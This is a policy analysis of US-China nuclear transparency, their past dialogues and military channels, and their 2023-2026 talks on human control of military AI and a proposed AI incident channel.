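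The case for secrecy should also weaken as the arsenal grows. In 2003 the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin distinguished five kinds of nuclear openness: about strategy, weapon types, numbers, nuclear activities and site visits. China was then open about its strategy and generous with visits, but relied on ambiguity about numbers. Li expected China to become more open, partly because mobile missiles, which are harder to find, would reduce its need for that ambiguity. China has since deployed more mobile missiles and passed 600 warheads by outside estimates, but still publishes no total. Its leaders may believe that American technology has improved just as fast, or secrecy may have become a habit. Outsiders can't tell which, and that uncertainty is much of what Americans object to.

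### No first use

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese experts mostly think openness about intentions matters more than openness about forces, and by that standard they consider China more transparent than the United States. Americans reply that the pledge is neither binding nor verifiable.

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research group, described unofficial meetings where Americans and Chinese argued over China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans seemed to respect nobody who took the pledge seriously, and suspected their Chinese counterparts of being unable or unwilling to discuss the real policy. The Chinese could not see why a country with overwhelming conventional forces would refuse to make a promise that a much weaker one had made, and attributed the refusal to arrogance.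 American officials usually explain it instead by saying that allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the possibility of American first use to deter an attack.

The pledge has little credibility on its own, but conduct can make it more credible. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, as China long did, cannot easily launch a surprise attack. China's recent build-up makes the pledge harder to assess, and Jenkins told the senators that she had questions about how the two fitted together. But a country that intends to absorb a first strike and retaliate may also need a larger force, so the growth alone does not show whether the pledge is credible.

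The United States has accepted an unverifiable promise from China when it gave up little by doing so. In June 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that neither country would aim its nuclear missiles at the other. Crews can retarget a missile in minutes, so either country could make the promise with almost no sacrifice and break it just as easily.

### The scientists' exchanges

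In the 1980s, nuclear scientists became the first Chinese specialists to regularly attend international meetings on these subjects. Witherspoon and colleagues report that at first they would discuss only technical matters, but over time they made friends among foreign scientists, came to trust them and began to talk about policy. Italian and American colleagues helped Chinese institutions host meetings and helped young Chinese scientists study abroad. Some of those students later took leading roles in China's nuclear dialogues.

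From the mid-1990s, the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked directly with their Chinese counterparts. They focused on verification and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, where better methods in either country would make both safer. They held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998.

The espionage disputes that followed ended the programme. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors later dropped 58 of the 59 charges against Lee, and scholars disputed much of the Cox report. But an American intelligence assessment concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and listed contact with foreign scientists among several sources of China's progress. The scientists involved had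 not fallen out, but the exchanges depended on their governments trusting them with secrets, and Washington no longer did.

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences continued to meet with Chinese experts, and in 2008 the two sides published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. They agreed on definitions of about 1,000 terms, far more than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has produced for AI, but could not agree on how to define some important ones, including "limited deterrence".

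### The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues

The most sustained nuclear contact was a pair of semi-official dialogues that met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, with half the meetings in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Academics, officials and military officers took part. Pacific Forum CSIS's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (2015) records about 80 participants and observers at one Beijing meeting. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency provided most of the money, about $5 million in all, or roughly $330,000 a year.

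In *Taking Stock* (2020), Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who helped run the meetings, collected participants' assessments, which Witherspoon and colleagues summarise. One American said he had learned that China decides its nuclear strategy through long and intense deliberation, and that its forces did not contradict its no-first-use pledge. A Chinese participant had learned that Russia and North Korea influence American nuclear policy more than China does. The Americans also watched their Chinese counterparts argue with each other about no first use. This was probably more informative than a prepared statement, although experts may stage a disagreement when they know they have an audience.

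Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote that the two sides "came to understand each other". She also thought that meeting the same people regularly had built personal trust and professional credibility. Others also claimed that the talks had produced more than understanding.

In *二轨和1.5轨中美战略核对话*, the Chinese version of his review of Track 2 and Track 1.5 US-China strategic nuclear dialogues, Santoro (2022) writes that the experts needed several years to build trust or, more precisely, rules of engagement that let them discuss serious matters. They had started from different meanings of "strategic stability". Americans used the term narrowly, for preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese used it to cover all of foreign policy. A Chinese delegate who brought up Taiwan in a nuclear meeting therefore considered it relevant. Santoro adds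 that for a long time the two sides mostly explained their positions and seldom discussed what to do about them.

The dialogues also gave the Chinese military more experience talking to foreigners about nuclear weapons. The Second Artillery, the PLA force in charge of land-based nuclear missiles, began sending officers to such meetings in the 1990s, at first only to observe. Later it let its instructors take part, and one of them published an article arguing for greater nuclear transparency. A participant in a related series of crisis-management meetings told Witherspoon and colleagues that ideas from those talks helped inspire China's creation of a national security commission in 2013. But this claim rests on one anonymous interview, and Xi had other reasons to want one.

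These gains did not keep the dialogues going. The Americans wanted to move to official talks and the Chinese did not, and China began to send more junior and less relevant officers. A Chinese participant complained of visa delays and harassment at American airports. According to The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy*, the Pentagon agency ended the programme in March 2020, when the Trump administration was also frustrated by China's refusal to join three-way arms control talks. The American government had paid for the dialogues largely to learn about China, and apparently decided it was no longer learning enough from them. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), Michael Wheeler had advised Americans not to expect much from such talks but to continue them.

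Some of the contacts lasted. A dozen experts from the two countries held a workshop in September 2020, and unofficial in-person meetings resumed in March 2024. But Liu Chong, of a leading Chinese government think tank, found that earlier understandings were eroding (translation reposted by csloh, 2024). Liu thought the Americans no longer seemed willing to accept that both countries must be able to retaliate after a first strike. Some Chinese scholars inferred that Washington might one day consider or threaten a pre-emptive nuclear attack. If his account of the talks is accurate, each side needs to keep renewing its understanding of the other, because policies and participants change.

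### Military channels and their interruptions

In January 1998 the American and Chinese armed forces signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular meetings on safety at sea. Unlike the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, it contained no rules for captains or pilots. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA officer now at Tsinghua University, says that the Americans used the meetings to complain about particular incidents, while the Chinese wanted the United States to reduce or end its surveillance near the Chinese coast.

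On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. American officials had trouble getting anyone senior in Beijing to answer the phone. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. The 1998 agreement helped little because it provided for meetings but not for emergencies.

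In February 2008, the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link. The link made calling easier, but neither side had to answer. The two militaries added voluntary rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but close encounters continued. In December 2022, according to the US military, a Chinese pilot flew within 20 feet of an American aircraft over the South China Sea.

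Both governments have interrupted military contacts to punish the other, though since 2010 China has done so more often.

| Date | Cause | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing | The United States suspended high-level military exchanges | Contacts resumed in late 1993 |
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake | China suspended military exchanges | Defence talks resumed in January 2000 |
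| April 2001 | The EP-3 collision | The United States cut back military exchanges | Regular defence talks resumed in December 2002 |
| January 2010 | The United States approved $6.4 billion of arms for Taiwan | China suspended most military exchanges | Talks resumed by the end of the year |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings | Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 |
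| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended nuclear arms control talks | No further formal round by December 2026 |

China's announcement in August 2022 did not mention the telephone link, but the link failed when it was next needed. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Lewis (2023) notes in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control* that Beijing refused the call. The Chinese defence ministry later said that by shooting down the balloon the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

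### The consultation of 2023

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control for the first time since the Obama administration. The Americans proposed notification of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and arrangements to avoid dangerous incidents in space. None of these would have limited China's arsenal or revealed where its missiles were.

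In Global Times' *China-US arms control consultations to build on trust ahead of APEC* (2023), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said China was willing to talk in order to persuade Washington to be a responsible nuclear power. Yang Xiyu, from a think tank under the Chinese foreign ministry, accused Washington of "bandit logic" for treating China's much smaller arsenal as a threat. He thought Americans were worried about losing their nuclear monopoly, not about their security. If he is right, more information about Chinese forces would do little to reassure them.

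By May 2024 China had given no substantive answer to the three proposals and had declined a second meeting. But it was also waiting for an answer to a proposal of its own. Jenkins told the senators that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal on no first use, and that other parts of the US government would have to consider it. Each side had offered the kind of measure it thought should come first.

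On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the consultations and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing gave up very little by doing this, since it had already declined to meet again. But when China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific that September, the Pentagon said China had given it some advance notice.

### What the interruptions say about trust

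If these contacts had built trust between the governments, officials would probably have called each other early in emergencies and kept talking through unrelated quarrels. China did neither after the balloon incident or Pelosi's visit. But crisis contact has worked at least once. In January 2021, after rioters attacked the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart because American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack. The Chinese general took the call. He may not have trusted Milley, but both men had an obvious interest in talking.

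Disclosure and safeguards offer no more evidence of trust. China's advance notice to the United States of a 2024 missile test revealed little, and it protected both countries, since an unannounced launch could have triggered an American missile warning. Both countries have also increased their safeguards. China has added warheads, and the United States is planning the Golden Dome missile shield.

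The Chinese explanation is that no channel can be kept separate from American conduct. In his introduction to Liu's article, Jingdong Yuan, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's programme on China and Asian security, attributes the many interruptions largely to what China sees as American disregard for its basic interests, above all over Taiwan. This fits the view that trust results from conduct. If Washington's conduct towards Taiwan shows its intentions, Chinese officials see little reason to attend a meeting where Americans tell them those intentions are good.

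In June 2023 Beijing refused a meeting between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu. US officials wanted the two men to talk because relations were bad. Washington had sanctioned Li for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first.

China's reluctance to discuss crisis management may also serve to keep American forces at a distance, as Witherspoon and colleagues note. Chinese officers have compared crisis arrangements to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. A reliable phone line makes it safer for American ships and planes to operate near China, so they may come more often. If American commanders aren't sure that China will answer, they have a reason to stay further away. For years, China's position was that there would be no crisis unless the United States caused one, and the two militaries didn't hold their first working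 group on crisis communications until October 2020.

Both versions explain why China suspends talks, but neither suggests that the talks had built trust. The seat belt argument would apply even if each side understood the other perfectly, because it depends on the danger of a misunderstanding being useful. This is a problem for people who value talks only for the information they provide, since they usually assume that both sides want to avoid misjudgement. China has some interest in avoiding it, but that interest is limited, or was until recently.

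### Nuclear talks in 2026

Conditions for negotiation worsened for much of 2026. New START expired in February, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In July China tested another missile over the Pacific. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the test highlighted uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces. The State Department responded by again pressing China to negotiate, according to GZH's *Departamento de Estado dos EUA pressiona China a entrar em negociações* (2026).

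China's public position had not changed. People's Daily's *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?*, published in March, argued that the United States and Russia own about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and should reduce them first. It also listed treaties that Washington had abandoned, including the ABM and INF treaties. That record gives Beijing fair reason to doubt that the next American president will keep a promise made by the current one.

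Quieter contacts were more promising. American and Chinese officials met on the margins of international meetings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In October, CNN reported that the two sides were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, which relays the CNN report, Chinese officials first raised the idea earlier in the year, and the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The United States was also open to discussing access to test sites. The discussions were informal and had produced no agreement.

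A Chinese offer of visits is less surprising than it sounds. Li Bin described China as generous about visits in 2003, while it kept its numbers ambiguous, and a laboratory tour does not reveal where the missiles are. The visits could still be useful because they would revive the kind of contact that ended in the 1990s, and a well-prepared inspection of a test site might help resolve the American allegation.

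At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi also repeated China's old call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association noticed that his published statement omitted China's usual condition for joining arms control, which is that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission might have been a concession, or only a courtesy from the host.

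Trump's own account suggests that the condition remains. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. That would reduce the US stockpile from about 3,700 warheads to about 1,700, and its advantage over China's 600 or so from about six to one to less than three to one. This is Trump's paraphrase, not a Chinese offer. But if it is roughly accurate, he learned something about what China would want in return, and he told reporters that such a cut would be very hard for him to make. In Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026), he says that Xi agrees with the concept of limits. Bessent, the treasury secretary, described "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews.

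The day after the summit, Trump said China would catch up with the United States within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). To match the current American arsenal in that time, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which could mean adding as few as 65 or 70 a year. Trump may have been speaking loosely, but the meeting does not seem to have given him a more accurate picture of the Chinese arsenal.

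In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly drive the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does. If he is right, the promised dialogue could help even without a treaty. A Chinese contributor to the Arms Control Association's magazine complained in July that Washington had never taken Chinese concerns seriously. That is a different problem, since Americans may understand those concerns quite well and still refuse to stop arming Taiwan or to adopt a no-first-use policy.

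Xi seemed to want more crisis communication than China once did. Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reports that he called for mechanisms to prevent crises and reduce misjudgement. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, he also warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, and urged the three powers to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues. Taiwan is the most sensitive of these issues for Beijing. In 1982 the United States assured Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling the island arms.

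## US-China talks on AI and nuclear weapons since 2023

In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi and Biden endorsed a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, even though the United States had approved another $2 billion of arms for Taiwan in October. The two governments have evidently found AI easier to discuss than their arsenals. How much they have agreed on is less clear, because each government gave its own account after most of these meetings.

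### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were ready to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China also announced talks on AI, but did not limit them to risk.

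That difference mattered when officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting at least partly as a matter of relations with Washington. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

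One day of talks can't have taught either side much about the other's forces. The Americans did learn that Beijing would not discuss the dangers of AI without also discussing chips, which was useful for planning another round.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary includes the same point, and both accounts contain a call for prudence in developing military AI.

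The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the sentence, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained a broader commitment. China gave up slightly more, since it usually resists American proposals on nuclear weapons and wants a pledge of no first use in return, which it did not get. But this concession was very weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government could have made it as easily as a benign one. Nobody could check compliance, so Chinese leaders could have endorsed the sentence even if they secretly planned to automate a retaliatory strike.

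The promise is still fairly believable, because Xi has spent years tightening his personal control of the armed forces and is unlikely to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But an American analyst could have reached that conclusion before the Lima meeting.

The Lima sentence ruled out less than many headlines implied. The 2022 American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software may still detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a leader who approves the recommendation four minutes later complies with the agreement. A government could even argue that a system that launches automatically after a nuclear attack on its capital complies, because the leader made the decision when he switched it on.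 Neither government has said whether it would accept that argument.

No inspector could confirm compliance, for the same reasons that AI is hard to verify in general. A government that violated the commitment would face real embarrassment for breaking its own president's promise, but only if the violation became public, perhaps through a defector or a leaked manual.

How the negotiations unfolded may be more informative than their result. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official responsible for arms control, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitments that the United States, Britain and France had already made on human control of nuclear weapons. In September China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul but did not join about 60 other countries in endorsing the final document. In November, more than six months after Dean's appeal, it agreed to a single sentence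 on the subject with the United States alone.

The negotiators have not published their drafts, so what they learned from each other is partly guesswork. The Americans would have seen which words the Chinese struck out. If the US proposed its own broader wording and China accepted only the part about the decision to use nuclear weapons, this would suggest that China wanted to remain free to use AI in warning or planning. But the Chinese may equally have objected to copying an American text. The Americans would also have learned which Chinese ministries had to approve the sentence, and perhaps how long the military took to answer. The Chinese learned that Washington would settle for less than its own policy required.

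Beijing had broken off the nuclear consultations over Taiwan, but it still agreed to this sentence. Its leaders may have thought the subject too important to use as a punishment, or the sentence may have committed them to so little that withholding it would not have hurt Washington. Knowing which explanation is right would help American officials predict what China would do in the next dispute.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

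Trump's first agreement with Xi on AI talks came soon after the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The accusation, made in April 2026, concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) traced the accusation to American firms' suspicions that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers. Trump nevertheless went to Beijing in May, where he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

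Observers disagree about how much this mattered. The Heritage Foundation's (2026) list of the main announcements in the White House fact sheet on the summit includes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", understandings on Iran and North Korea, and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats the AI discussion as possibly the summit's most important result.

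The two sides also gave different accounts of who needed the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. A government that believes this will probably see proposals for restraint as an attempt to slow its progress. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation.

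Xi held talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also announced a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) described the meeting due by November as the "next exchange", which implies that officials had already held at least one.

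The Chinese account was vaguer. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, discuss its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. He also wanted people to keep control of the technology. The report does not mention the incident channel, but it covers only one morning's talks.

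The two governments did not fully agree even on what to call the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese statement of 26 September still called the talks an AI dialogue. The name matters because a small, twenty-year-old program could misread a radar signal and cause a false nuclear alarm, and a dialogue on super intelligence could easily leave such programs out.

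### What each side reported from Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). Trump mentioned super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The report uses Trump's term in his remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's, and it does not mention military AI. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" they had announced in May, but the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable.

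On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed that superintelligence needs at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails", again without details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that this was new for Trump, who had insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation. The White House also published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security*.

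Bessent's claim about military decisions, also made on 20 November, went further than either president's reported remarks. He told CNBC that super intelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and according to The Straits Times he counted this among the trip's major achievements. His claim is compatible with Xi's general statement about human control, and Xi may have said more in private than Xinhua reported. But if an American later accused China of breaking the agreement, the only source they could cite would be a television interview with an American minister.

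| Statement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy, 2022 | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | How well the people involved must understand the software |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The warnings, analysis and advice that come before the decision |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | Whether this includes the armed forces, and who must be in control |
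| Bessent after Shenzhen, 2026 | Major military operations | What counts as "major", and what a person must do to be "involved" |

Trump, Xi and Putin had handled nuclear risk differently on 19 November, when they agreed on a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published nearly identical texts, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders' names. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, covering reform of the United Nations, oil products, the International Criminal Court and a promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. The governments could therefore agree on a common text when they wanted one, but they did not produce one on AI in the armed forces.

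Xi also does not seem to have repeated the Lima sentence in Washington or Shenzhen, at least in Xinhua's accounts. That would be worrying if repeating it had become routine, but two short press reports are too little to suggest that China has abandoned it. The United States could find out whether China still supports the sentence by proposing it for the next joint text.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. 杨 and 王 do not mention one, and neither does The Straits Times. The presidents' conversation may have taken its place.

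### How an incident channel would work

As of 19 November, the two governments had not settled the details of the incident channel, and its usefulness will depend on those details.

The two governments must first decide which events require a message. For nuclear risk, any malfunction that the other side could mistake for an attack would be a better trigger than an accident caused by AI, because operators may need days to discover whether AI was the cause. If an American program meant to test the security of American networks spreads into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials need to hear about it immediately, whether or not AI was involved.

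The threshold determines how serious an event must be before a country has to send a notice. If it is too low, officials will receive so many trivial notices that they may stop reading them carefully. If it is too high, no notice will be sent in the early hours of an accident, when it would help most. One rule would require a notice when a malfunction spreads to the other country's networks, or when a warning-system fault changes the alert level of nuclear forces. Chinese officials might reject the second condition because the notice would reveal that their alert level had changed.

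Each side also needs a contact point. The State Department has a centre, staffed around the clock, that exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. China would need an office with similar hours and quick access to both the military and the civilian regulators. Its duty officer should be allowed to acknowledge a message without asking a superior, and both sides should agree in advance that doing so admits nothing. Without such rules, one side may refuse contact, as China did after the balloon incident when it declined the American call on the military telephone link set up in 2008.

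A government can report only what it knows, so companies and military units must be required to inform it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to report one that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. Beijing may therefore know about a civilian accident long before Washington does, although neither set of rules requires anyone to tell a foreign government. Reports of faults in nuclear warning systems would have to come through each military's chain of command.

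The last problem is protecting secrets. A first message could give the time of the malfunction, the kind of system involved, what the other side might observe and whether the operators had stopped it. It would not need to include the program's code, the weakness that caused the fault or the location of any military unit. Companies would also want assurances that the other government would not use their reports to justify sanctions or lawsuits. Without those assurances, a Chinese company might fear that it would lose its remaining access to American chips if it admitted an accident.

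When a channel exists, officials can also draw conclusions from silence. In a hypothetical case, an unknown program disrupts American networks, and officials put the chance of a Chinese accident at 80% and of a Chinese attack at 20%. They expect China to send a notice within an hour after 70% of accidents, and a false one after 30% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance of an accident rises to about 90%. If none arrives within the hour, it falls to 63%, and the chance of an attack rises to 37%. Without the channel, silence would not have changed these estimates. A channel that works badly could therefore make an accident look more like an attack, which is a strong reason to test it often and measure how quickly the other side answers.

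The notices become more reliable if the other side can check part of them. An attacker can easily invent an apology, but the victim can check a list of the networks the program has entered against its own records. The attacker knows where its program went and could give a true list, but it would be less willing to do so because the list would also help the victim remove the program.

### What the talks should aim for

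Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government think tank in Beijing, thinks the two sides first need a shared vocabulary for risk. Trump's remark that he and Xi had not discussed definitions gives this proposal some support. "Loss of control", for example, could mean that a model ignores its operators or that criminals have stolen it, and an official deciding whether to send an incident report needs to know which. But defining words can take years, as the five recognised nuclear powers found when they wrote their nuclear glossary. The two governments could avoid much of the delay by defining only the dozen or so terms that an incident report would use.

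Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, emphasises confidence-building, which usually means measures such as notifications and hotlines. He also supports strict controls on chip exports, so he evidently thinks the United States can compete with China and talk to it at the same time. Chinese officials may be harder to convince of the value of confidence-building measures, since many expect good conduct to come first.

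The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours dialogue without binding commitments. This suits a subject in which neither side can verify much. A binding promise would probably constrain the United States more than China, because journalists, courts and Congress make an American violation more likely to come to light. But a government can easily drop a non-binding statement, and the other side learns little from it.

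Brookings recommends practical cooperation, which would let each side observe how the other behaves instead of relying on what it says. For nuclear risk, specialists from both countries could invent a set of satellite and radar signals, including some false alarms, and compare how their methods handle them. Neither country would have to reveal its real sensors. A Chinese team that hid its method's failures would risk being caught when the Americans ran the same test. The exercise might still reveal weaknesses that the real systems share, so the armed forces would probably want to approve the data first.

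The four proposals differ mostly in what should come first, and the governments could pursue several at once. None requires trust at the start. Joint work comes closest to creating the conditions for trust, because participants could gradually share results that might embarrass them and see whether the other side used those results against them.

### A warm welcome and new chip controls

Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November. According to 張, it was the first time he had personally greeted an arriving foreign leader since becoming president, and it returned a similar courtesy from Trump in Maryland in September. The two men hugged. Trump called the welcome a great victory for the United States, and in Xinhua's account he spoke of a deepening friendship.

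Two days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a rule tightening China's access took effect on the day the presidents met. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Beijing has promised to retaliate against such curbs.

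In September Xi had said that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, but by November both were more guarded. The Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced American chip that Chinese customers could buy with a licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own supply. He meant this as a sign of Chinese weakness, though a government would also do this if it expected Washington to cut off the chips later. Trump said after the trip that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

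These safeguards are better evidence than the hug because they hurt companies in both countries. American companies lose sales, and Chinese companies must use what Bessent considers much worse chips. Trump gave the reason for the controls when he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. That seems accurate and would be consistent with a sincere wish to avoid accidents.

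The talks survived the quarrel over chips, which is a more hopeful sign. China cancelled military talks in 2022 and nuclear consultations in 2024 to punish the United States over Taiwan, but it did not call off the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese leaders had other reasons to go ahead, though. They were hosting a regional summit that week and wanted to preserve a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Kuo Yu-jen, a China specialist in Taiwan, said that the three summits of 2026 had served Beijing's goal of "dragging things out". If he is right, China would keep the meetings going whether or not it trusted Trump.

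Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfil its side of a promise step by step, not all at once. He was talking about trade, but the approach shows how two governments can cooperate with little trust, because each step risks little and a government that feels cheated can stop. It is hard to apply to human control of nuclear weapons because neither side can see whether the other has taken its step.

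No crisis has yet tested the incident channel, so there is no evidence of how either government would use it. Neither government has publicly disclosed a failure in its military AI that the other could exploit. The friendship between Trump and Xi has probably made meetings easier to arrange, and a president who likes his counterpart may be slower to assume the worst about an accident. But so far neither leader has visibly taken a risk on military AI because of their friendship.

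### What finance officials can do about nuclear risk

Bessent's role gives the AI talks some advantages. He can speak to Trump directly, and he regularly negotiates with He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's trade talks, who also attended the Shenzhen meeting. Economic officials can deal with companies that build AI, and they are best placed to trade access to chips for something China could offer. The Treasury also oversees the US government's work with banks on cybersecurity. If a malfunctioning program shut down payments in both countries, Bessent and He would be sensible people to call, and a quick explanation might keep a financial accident from becoming a military crisis.

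They could also pass a political message in a nuclear emergency because both can reach their presidents, but neither controls the forces involved. A finance official does not normally know how the military's warning software works, has no authority to reveal its procedures, and cannot judge whether a Chinese description of a missile alert makes sense. The Soviet diplomats at SALT similarly lacked information about their own country's missiles.

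The economic channel also makes it tempting to trade one subject for another. An American negotiator who wants China to buy soybeans may hesitate to press it about military AI, and a Chinese negotiator may delay an incident agreement until Washington relaxes its chip controls. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese delegate may therefore suspect that Bessent's safety proposals are meant to protect that lead.

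Agreements between leaders also need agencies that can carry them out. Asia Society argues that mistrust and competition remain fundamental obstacles, but weak bureaucracies can stop cooperation even when leaders want it. Without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps, leaders produce "a channel rather than a process". The problem is particularly serious in Washington, where many senior officials leave when the presidency changes hands. For nuclear weapons, the agencies would have to include the defence ministries and the commands that run the forces.

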